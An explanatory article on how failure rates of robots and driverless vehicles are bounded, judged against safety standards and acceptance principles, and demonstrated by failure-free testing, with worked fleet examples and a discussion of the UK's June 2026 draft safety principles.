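# Unmeasured Failure Rates in Robots and Autonomous Vehicles: What Is Acceptable and What Safety Standards Require

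## Why a behaviour that usually works can be unacceptable in a machine that moves

Robots and driverless vehicles sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out with wheels, arms or grippers, often close to people. Engineers describe their safety partly through failure rates, meaning how often a stated behaviour goes wrong per hour, per mile, or per occasion when the machine needs it. For many behaviours, this rate is unmeasured. The machine almost always behaves correctly when observed, but no evidence sets a useful upper limit on how often it fails. Somebody still has to decide whether the machine may operate among the public.

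The decision comes up more often now. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use the term for systems that can learn from, reason about and act in the physical world, and they count physical harm among the risks. According to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post that draws together work from 2025 and 2026, foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) are already in the control loops of cars, drones, warehouse fleets and humanoid robots. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which include common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Older safety engineering still applies to these systems, but McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in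 *The Safety of Autonomy* that engineers have to supplement it, above all where machine learning does the perceiving and deciding.

### Behaviours, demands and rates

A behaviour is something the whole machine should do in a describable situation. For example, a warehouse robot should stop for a person in the aisle, and a car should give way to a cyclist before turning across the cycle lane. Each occasion that calls for the behaviour is a demand. Some functions run continuously, without separate demands, so engineers count their failures per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example of each measure. A reactor protection system has a required probability of failure on demand, and an aircraft's flight control has a required failure rate per flight hour. Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the number of demands per hour gives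 the hourly failure rate, so you need both numbers to work out how many failures to expect.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how much a failure matters. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, engineers grade each hazardous event on three criteria. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains them using the example of headlights going out on a dark, winding country road. Severity is how badly the event could injure someone, from S0 to S3. Exposure is how often the operating situation arises, from E0 to E4. Controllability is whether anyone can still act to prevent the injury. A driverless car loses much of this controllability because nobody is ready at the wheel, though a pedestrian may still be able to jump clear.

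ISO 26262 defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a technology poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. A car can do well in every scenario its testers thought of while its average risk remains unknown, because the average also depends on how often each scenario occurs on the road, including scenarios nobody listed.

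A failure rate also applies only to particular operating conditions. A machine's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists weather, geography, time of day, and traffic and road features among these conditions. Littlewood likewise argues that the reliability of ordinary software can only mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system may be far more dependable at one site than at another.

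Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation is the wider task of showing that the system, as specified and built, is safe and suitable in real use. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses "validation" more narrowly for software, to mean confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on the standard's vocabulary, notes that this leaves engineers with no term for software that meets its specification but still acts wrongly in circumstances the specification left out. Such failures are the usual worry with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Developers resort to training because nobody can write a complete specification of, for example, what a cyclist looks like.

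### What changes when the output is movement

A program that answers written questions correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 is very good, and its user can often discard the wrong answer. Errors by a machine that moves are harder to discard, because its developer cannot undo an injury such as a broken hip. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn on the Effective Altruism Forum that misaligned or misused robots can cause irreversible physical harm at scale, and that embodiment may make a system much harder to roll back or shut off.

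A person also has little time to check what the machine does. The European Commission divides the driving task into operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, which take milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as overtaking, which take seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in one second. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that real-time control programs commonly repeat their cycle 10 to 100 times a second. A human supervisor can watch such a machine and sometimes interrupt it, but cannot approve each output.

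A machine that moves can endanger people who had no say in the risk. Unlike a passenger, who chose to get into the driverless car, a cyclist in the next lane did not agree to the risk, gains little from the ride and may not know that the car has no driver. The passenger's consent therefore cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, and regulators look for another standard. Under the EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is greater for occupants and other road users than it would be with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

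The last difference is that a flaw in a software release is present in every vehicle that runs it, on the same day, whereas a bad human driver is only one driver. None of those vehicles can hand over to another that runs the same release without the flaw. The problem has long been familiar in engineering. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a design weakness as one that all products of a type share, and lists among the causes a missing requirement, poor verification and a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one.

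### The arithmetic of a fleet

A small failure rate can produce frequent failures when many cars share the same behaviour. Suppose a car gives way correctly to a cyclist 99.99% of the time, so it fails in one encounter out of 10,000. If an operator runs 2,000 of these cars and each has five such encounters a day, the fleet has 10,000 encounters a day and fails, on average, once a day.

Butler and Finelli supply the formula for the chance of seeing any failure at all. If each demand fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one failure in $n$ demands is $1-(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is very nearly $1-e^{-np}$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, what an observer sees depends almost entirely on where the observer stands:

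| Observation | Demands | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of 1,000 trials | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| One car for a year | 1,825 | 0.18 | 17% |
| The fleet for a day | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| The fleet for a week | 70,000 | 7 | 99.9% |

Someone who rode in a single car every day would wait five and a half years, on average, for the first failure and would reasonably call the car reliable, while the fleet's operator would handle a failure most days.

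Whether this failure rate is tolerable depends on how severe the failures are. If the vehicles only hesitate for a moment, the failures are a nuisance, but if one in a hundred knocks down a cyclist, the fleet injures three or four people a year through this behaviour alone. Driving involves many other behaviours, and failures in those can cause more injuries.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on which part fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models an automated car that meets hazards at junctions. In its worst case, the driving policy, the part that chooses manoeuvres, fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ in every hazardous state, even with the help of a safety monitor. The chance of an accident, serious or minor, then passes 3% after 9,100 hours, a little over a year of continuous driving. At that rate, about 60 of 2,000 such cars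 would have an accident in that time. In the same model, a perception system with a higher failure probability, $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$, had a smaller effect on safety. These are model results and depend on the hazards included, but they suggest that the size of a failure rate alone does not show how dangerous the failure is.

### How a fault that always recurs can have a rate

The fleet example treats failure like the roll of a die, and an attentive reader may object that software does not roll dice. The objection has a long history. IEC 61508 sorts failures into two classes, and Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, reproduces both definitions. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from degradation, as when a bearing wears out or a solder joint cracks. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic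 way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something of that kind can remove it. (Morgan finds the first definition incomplete, and offers as a test case stray photons that change a bit in memory.)

All software failures are systematic, and so are the errors of a learned component whose training data left something out. Probability still applies to them, because a program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but the process that delivers the input can be random. Some engineers have concluded that probability does not apply to software, on the grounds that a program is either right or wrong and a wrong one should be fixed. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* calls that argument incorrect.

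Littlewood attributes the confusion to the word "systematic", which describes how a fault causes a failure once its trigger is present, not when the trigger will next occur. Butler and Finelli agree with much of the sceptics' case. Software does not wear out and its faults are there from the beginning, and to that extent they think it meaningless to talk of its reliability. But software receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its surroundings, so its errors also occur unpredictably.

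Suppose the fault in the invented fleet is a training error that makes the car misjudge every cyclist who tows a trailer. If one cyclist in 10,000 on these streets tows a trailer, the failure rate is one in 10,000 demands. That rate depends on the town as well as the software. If the operator expands to a city where trailers are ten times as common, the rate there will be ten times as high with the same software.

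In the same example, the formula can be misleading because it assumes that every demand carries the same risk and that failures are independent, whereas real triggers often occur in clusters. If the trigger were low winter sun, the fleet might go months without a failure and then have dozens across the city in one afternoon. The average could still be one a day, but emergency services would have to deal with dozens at once.

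### Low, high or unbounded

An assessor may know that a failure rate is acceptable, know that it is too high, or know too little to say. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptable level is one failure per million demands. If the cars have met ten million representative demands and failed once, the rate is low enough. If they have met one million and failed a hundred times, it is too high, and the question is whether to repair or withdraw them. If they have met one thousand and never failed, the rate is still unmeasured and the assessor knows very little about it. A car at the acceptable level would produce that clean record 99.9% of the time, but a car a hundred times worse would still produce it 90% of the time.

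Strigini (2021) considers a car that has driven a million miles without killing anyone, and asks how we know that it would kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, and not one per 10 million. We don't know, because a car with the higher death rate would still drive a million miles without a death about nine times in ten. Strigini adds that the answer would be easy if there had been deaths. How many miles would be enough is a separate calculation, and the totals are large.

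Recorded failures are not always enough to calculate a failure rate, either. An operator may have three incident reports but not know how many times its cars encountered the situation.

Faults that appear too rarely to show up in testing can still be numerous enough to matter. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM software products, with the faults sorted by how often each would appear. In every product, the rarest class held 31 to 34% of the faults, and a fault in that class would appear about once in 5,000 years of running. No test of a single copy will find it. But across 2,000 copies running continuously, each such fault would appear about every two and a half years, and a large program can contain many of them.

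A learned component's failure rate may also have been measured on inputs that differ from those it will meet in use. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) defines the safety of such a component through its probability of failure over the distribution of inputs in its operating domain, but acknowledges that nobody can fully characterise that distribution for something as complex as driving. Engineers can instead compute a measured failure rate, which depends on which inputs they chose and how heavily they weighted each one. The simplest version treats all inputs as equally likely, which they are not on a real street. A figure of "99.99% correct" may therefore be accurate for a test set but poorly predict how the component will perform on a wet November evening.

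A developer who changes software after a dangerous failure can also lose knowledge of its failure rate, because the changed software is strictly speaking a new item. Littlewood observes that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make it. The cautious course is to count only the failure-free running since the last change. This rule is severe for a fleet that receives a new release every few weeks, because each release restarts the count.

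### Human drivers have unmeasured rates too

None of this shows that an unmeasured failure rate is high. It may be lower than any human driver's, and a cautious regulator who keeps the machine off the road may be keeping a dangerous human on it. People could not pass the test applied to the machine either, because human performance on many single behaviours is also unmeasured. A licensing examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and does not ask for a failure rate per cyclist encountered.

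Even where a standard does compare machines with humans, the human figure tends to come from crashes. Betschinske and colleagues analyse a worked example from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. The example concerns automatic emergency braking that activates for no reason. Its benchmark is the distance human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the total distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions. This does not measure how often people brake needlessly. Betschinske and colleagues call the comparison conservative because most needless braking ends without a collision. The example also allows a correction for crashes that followed justified braking, but their share has to be estimated, for instance by simulation.

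The counterpoint is a good reply to anyone who would forbid a machine merely because one of its behaviours has an unmeasured failure rate, but it is a weaker argument for release. Human driving has an enormous record, and crash statistics put a limit on the total harm, though they reveal little about any one behaviour. A new software release has no such record on the day it goes out. Human mistakes also differ from driver to driver, while a blind spot in the software is in every car that runs it.

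## Setting how rare a dangerous failure must be

To judge a failure rate, people first need to set an acceptable limit, which they usually work out from how much harm is tolerable. The invented fleet of 2,000 cars encounters 3.65 million cyclists a year, and one in 100 of its failures to give way knocks a cyclist down. If the city will tolerate one such injury a year, the fleet may fail to give way 100 times a year, or once in 36,500 encounters. Its actual failure rate, one in 10,000, is 3.65 times that limit.

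In general, let $H$ be the tolerable number of injuries a year, $N$ the number of demands a year and $q$ the chance that a failure injures someone. The highest acceptable probability of failure per demand is then

$$p = \frac{H}{Nq}$$

An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example of the same conversion, with $q$ split into the chance that the failure happens where it can hurt someone, the chance that nobody averts the injury, and the chance that the injury is as severe as the one in question. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), developers need to validate these quantities for the system at hand, or at least justify using a rough figure. A developer who puts $q$ at one in a hundred when it is one in ten sets the target ten times too loose, and testing how often the car fails will not reveal the mistake.

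Engineers can estimate $N$ and $q$, but choosing $H$ means deciding how many injuries to accept. Most engineers never make that decision, because they work from bands of failure rates that a standards committee has already set.

### The bands in the standards

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range on two scales. One scale gives the probability of failure per demand and applies to functions that act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The other gives the failure rate per hour and applies to functions that act more often or run all the time, which includes nearly everything a moving robot does to avoid people. The two scales correspond because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that is needed once a year and fails once in ten demands fails about once in 100,000 hours. The ranges are a convention, and IEC 61508 does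 not derive them from accident records.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related controls of machinery, defines five performance levels. The designer finds the required level by asking whether an injury would be serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they could hardly avoid harm. The required level ranges from a, if all three answers are no, to e, if all three are yes. The 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1, required level d by default, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

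For cars, ISO 26262 turns the grades for severity, exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The worst grade on all three gives D, and each step down on any of them lowers the result by one letter. The ceiling is $10^{-8}$ dangerous hardware failures per hour for level D and $10^{-7}$ for levels B and C. According to a note in the standard, these values have no absolute significance and serve to compare a new design with existing ones.

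| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | Same SIL, failures per demand | ISO 13849-1 | ISO 26262, by its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | none | none | a | none |
| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | b and c | none |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | d | none |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | e | ASIL B and C |
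| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | none | ASIL D |

(Levels b and c meet at $3\times10^{-6}$.)

The best-known figure is just below the range in the table. Under aircraft certification guidance in Europe and the United States, each catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. This figure does have a derivation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. The authorities then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred. They acknowledged that the hundred was arbitrary, so the figure is accurate only to within perhaps a factor of ten.

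The SIL bands measure how often dangerous failures happen, not how often they hurt someone. If each car in the invented fleet drives ten hours a day, one failure in 36,500 encounters comes to about 1.4 failures per 100,000 hours, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. The example can tolerate that rate because only one failure in 100 hurts anyone. If every failure knocked a cyclist down, the same tolerance of one injury a year would put the limit at $1.4\times10^{-7}$ failures per hour, in the band for SIL 2.

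### Hardware has to meet the number, software does not

"SIL 3" on a product means roughly that its hardware fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours, though a reader may take the figure to cover the whole product. Engineers add up the known failure rates of relays, sensors and chips, allow for self-tests and duplicate channels, and show that the function's rate of dangerous random failures is within the SIL 3 range.

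Nobody does this calculation for the software. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that IEC 61508 has no explicit numerical requirement of this kind for software. The standard's figures apply to whole safety functions and concern random failures, not systematic ones such as software failures, though Ladkin does not necessarily support that distinction. For software, the SIL determines how rigorous the development has to be. ISO 13849-1 and ISO 26262 work in much the same way, with stricter methods for software at higher levels. DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, also states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate.

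A car's computer can therefore meet the ASIL D hardware target of $10^{-8}$ per hour while the software running on it fails to give way to one cyclist in 10,000. The target limits how often the computer breaks down, not how often a working computer makes a bad decision. The bands do not supply a measured rate for bad decisions and were not meant to, so a limit on the behaviour of the whole car has to come from somewhere else, usually by starting from a principle about acceptable risk.

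### Five ways to call a residual risk acceptable

ISO 21448 lists several such principles, and Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative in the literature. All of them require a benchmark to compare the risk with, and they can produce very different results for the same machine.

The British principle is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Whoever is responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. British transport appraisals value a prevented death at somewhat over £2 million. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent one death over the life of a fleet of 2,000 cars. At £500 a car, the sensor costs £1 million in total, and the operator has to fit it. At £1,500 a car, it costs more than the benefit, but not grossly more, so the operator probably still has to fit it. At £50,000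 a car, the operator may refuse. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds outer limits: it treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, whatever a remedy would cost, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, ALARP depends on what remedies exist and what they cost, so an acceptable risk can become unacceptable when sensors get cheaper.

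Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a criterion from railway engineering, bases its limit on the death rate of the people least likely to die. Its standard form uses a death rate from technical causes of $2\times10^{-4}$ a year for children between 5 and 15. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year, because people are exposed to many technical systems at once. This limit is lenient for driverless cars. About 1,600 people die on Great Britain's roads each year, or 2.4 per 100,000, so MEM would allow driverless cars alone to kill two-fifths as many people as all road traffic does now. The childhood rate is also out of date, since children of that age in rich countries now die less often than $2\times10^{-4}$ a year from all causes.

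The rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good", comes from French railways and requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. A close variant, GAME, replaces *aussi bon* with *équivalent*. If an airport's present shuttle trains injure one passenger in ten million trips, their replacement may not injure more. "Globally" means that the comparison applies to the total, so a designer may accept a few more falls at the doors in return for fewer collisions. The rule needs a comparable system with a safety record. For a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent is a taxi with a driver, so GAMAB becomes hard to distinguish from the next principle.

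Under that principle, called positive risk balance, an automated vehicle should cause less harm than human driving would. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a 2017 German government ethics commission and report that the German car industry in particular has followed it since. Whether a vehicle satisfies the principle depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A vehicle that killed one person per 100 million miles would therefore be safer than the US average but not the UK average.

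The commission asked for "at least a diminution in harm", which leaves open how large the reduction should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report that popularised the idea of releasing autonomous cars once they are 10% better than human drivers. They also cite a 2018 study in which a car four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but broad acceptance would require one a hundred times as safe. Applied to the American figure, these thresholds range from one death per 82 million miles to one per 7.4 billion.

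To derive an hourly limit, a developer also has to count hours of operation. *Risk Management Core* (2023) imagines 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, each running 22 hours a day all year, for a total of 8.03 million hours, and bases the accepted risk on accident data from human driving. If human-driven vans seriously injured one person per million hours (an invented rate), the automated vans would have to seriously injure fewer than eight people a year. A footnote in the EU's approval rules for automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data, though manufacturers may argue for a different one. The EU figure is a little stricter than the British record of one death per 192 million miles, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is $1.6\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. Under the EU criterion, a fleet running 7.3 million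 hours a year would be allowed about seven deaths in ten years.

Betschinske and colleagues mention an alternative, "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet and colleagues proposed. Read literally, it requires the whole fleet to complete its operating life without an incident. Over ten years the 2,000 cars drive 73 million hours, and for a 90% chance of no incident the rate has to stay below $1.4\times10^{-9}$ per hour. This is close to the aviation figure because the aviation guidance similarly describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. Unlike the other principles, this one becomes stricter as the fleet grows. With 100 million private cars driven an hour a day for ten years, the rate would have to stay below $3\times10^{-13}$ per hour, which no developer could realistically demonstrate.

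### The average driver and the careful one

Positive risk balance usually compares automated driving with human driving in general, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Many regulators prefer to compare it with a sober, alert and attentive driver. The EU's rules refer to a competent and carefully driven vehicle, and the new UN regulation on automated driving uses a "competent and careful human driver".

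The gap in safety between average and careful drivers depends on how much harm the worst drivers do. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 5% of the miles and caused 30% of the injuries, the remaining, careful drivers would injure people at 74% of the average rate per mile. A driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver would still be about a fifth more dangerous than the careful drivers.

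The careful driver is harder to find in statistics, though, because police record crashes but nobody records the miles that careful people drive. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, ask how to turn the EU's wording into quantitative criteria. They point to an early method in which expert assessors ride along and rate a human driver, and researchers use the ratings to derive acceptable ranges for measurable behaviour. So far it has a proof of concept for keeping distance behind another car on a motorway. Extending it to other situations in a car's operating domain, and to the driving cultures of different countries, would be a very large job.

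Even the average human driver is a less reliable benchmark than it seems. Koopman and Widen note that the fatality rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The human average also includes older cars and driving in snow and at dusk, while a new robotaxi may operate only in fair weather on city streets. A developer who compares the robotaxi with the national average can make it look several times safer without improving its safety.

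### The British draft of June 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. Under the Act, the statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with those vehicles than without them. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers.

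The Law Commissions had earlier put forward three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a vehicle that is safer overall than the average driver. All their respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. A companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 replies to the department's 2025 call for evidence, which divided along similar lines. Some respondents thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired, and read it as acceptance of today's road deaths, while others thought it realistic. Several objected that nobody has defined careful and competent driving, and a few added that case law has no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving either.

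The department gives several reasons for its choice. Careful and competent is already a higher standard than average. The UN regulation uses it too, and extra British requirements would delay deployment and any reduction in deaths it brings. Nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and many of the behaviours that respondents described as "higher than careful and competent" matched what others had listed under careful and competent. This overlap suggests that nobody has clearly defined the chosen standard either.

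Some respondents wanted a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one because early deployments in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Local collision records are also unreliable in places, and collision figures arrive only after ministers have had to decide. The draft instead lists ten principles about behaviour, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively, and adapting to road and weather conditions.

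The department's reasons for leaving out a number are sound, but a standard written as behaviours still needs some statement of how often each behaviour may fail, and the draft has none. The department considers that if a vehicle demonstrates careful and competent behaviours, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. A test drive can't establish this, because a car that fails to give way to one cyclist in 10,000 will demonstrate careful behaviour to almost any examiner.

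The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, an industry association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government had announced no decision by early December. The minister responsible, Lightwood, said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome.

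Operators hope to carry passengers in London, but in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee remained unconvinced that safety claims based on American cities will apply to London's road network. Under the draft's tenth principle, which addresses this concern, comparisons should represent similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US federal government was also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

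### When the average improves and one group is worse off

Every benchmark that adds up harm leaves out who is harmed, however accurately the harm is measured. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote a researcher, Goodall, who thinks a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives on balance.

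Less extreme versions are much more likely. Human drivers covering a fleet's mileage might seriously injure 20 people a year, 4 of them cyclists. If the fleet seriously injures 12 people, 8 of them cyclists, total serious injuries fall by 40% but serious injuries to cyclists double.

There is a serious argument for accepting this transfer of risk. Insisting that no group be worse off may keep the fleet off the road, and then eight more people are injured each year. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding such transfers arguably limits the technology's benefit, but they consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They think avoiding the transfers is a practical requirement, because the public is unlikely to accept new harm to an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one. They add that courts judge the particular event. Forty years of good driving do not excuse a driver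 who kills someone by running a red light, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer because it halved deaths elsewhere.

Developers often don't have to make this choice, because they can fix the behaviour that harms the group and keep the rest of the gain. This requires a limit on the behaviour itself. ISO 21448 already links every hazardous behaviour to an acceptance criterion, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* notes that the criteria can differ with the severity of the harm. Limits for each group of road users can be added to these criteria. Of the 59 respondents to the British call for evidence who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle of equality and fairness, and many wanted safety to improve for every group and not only on average. Under the draft's sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in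 risk to any group". That wording allows some increase, although the department also writes that the overall gain should not come at any group's expense.

EU law has a similar structure for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 9 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires risk management that leaves the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, at a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, and must consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The article gives no figure and does not name any of the five principles. It also doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, but the provider runs the risk management and so judges first. As adopted, the Act applies this duty to AI used as a safety component in machinery that needs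 outside assessment, which can include robots. Cars remain under vehicle-approval law, where the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules.

Limits on individual behaviours control the total risk only if someone adds them up. A developer who compares each of fifty behaviours with the whole human accident rate, and passes every comparison, could still have a car fifty times as dangerous as a human driver. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* lists the failure to add up the risks among the main faults of the example in ISO 21448. The aviation authorities avoided this problem by dividing their total among a hundred failure conditions. If a developer divides the EU's indicative $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour equally among fifty behaviours, each may cause no more than $2\times10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, or one death in 500 million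 hours. The 2,000 cars would need 68 years to drive that many hours.

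## How much failure-free operation supports a claimed rate

Even 68 years of fleet driving without a death would not show that a behaviour meets a limit of one death in 500 million hours. A fleet whose true rate was exactly at the limit would average one death in that time, but would have a 37% chance of having none. A tester needs a failure-free record several times longer than the claimed interval between failures to make luck an unlikely explanation.

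### Three over p

In the fleet example, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent demands was $1-(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to claim a failure probability below $p$ asks how often a machine that fails at exactly this rate would produce a clean record anyway, and chooses $n$ so that it happens at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

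The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. A worse machine would produce a clean record even less often, so the same $n$ is enough for it too. A tester who will accept only a 1% chance of passing a bad machine uses $\ln 0.01$, about $-4.6$, and needs $4.6/p$ clean demands. Engineers call these two levels 95% and 99% confidence. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 clean demands at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

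Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence in a limit means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the machine meets the limit, although Ladkin describes it in nearly those words. If a developer submits 100 releases that are all slightly worse than the limit, about five will pass even though none of them meets it. Calculating the probability that a particular release meets the limit also requires a prior estimate of how good the release was likely to be, which Bayesian methods combine with the test results.

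Machines that are better than the limit can also fail the test. A machine that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing $3/p$ demands without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

### What one failure does

A failure during the test need not end the claim, but it makes the test longer. The tester now has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. If $\lambda = np$ is the number of failures that a machine at the limit would expect, the condition is

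$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \le 0.05$$

which gives $\lambda = 4.74$, or about $4.7/p$ demands. The general formula in Betschinske and colleagues covers any number of failures:

| Failures allowed | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/p$ | $4.6/p$ |
| 1 | $4.7/p$ | $6.6/p$ |
| 2 | $6.3/p$ | $8.4/p$ |
| 5 | $10.5/p$ | $13.1/p$ |
| 10 | $17.0/p$ | $20.1/p$ |

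Longer tests are less likely to reject a good machine. In the first row, the machine cannot fail at all if it is to pass, but in the last row it can fail at 59% of the limiting rate and still pass at 95% confidence.

The tester has to choose the row before starting. Suppose someone plans a test of $3/p$ demands with no failures, sees one failure and carries on to $4.7/p$. A machine exactly at the limit then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. In the procedure they describe, a failure ends the test, and if it was severe enough, the engineers modify the system and start a new test. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, warns that after an early failure, the extra testing needed to reach the same confidence may exceed a complete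 new test.

### The hours behind each SIL

When a limit is per hour, hours take the place of demands. The SIL limits do not apply to software, but Ladkin works out how much clean running an assessor would need to show by testing alone that software met them. The last column adds how long the invented fleet of 2,000 cars, driving ten hours a day, would take to collect the hours:

| Level | Limit, failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Fleet time, 95% |
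|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 15 days |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5 months |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 46 million | 4 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 460 million | 41 years |

A developer who has only 20 prototypes before release would need four years for SIL 1 and 41 years for SIL 2.

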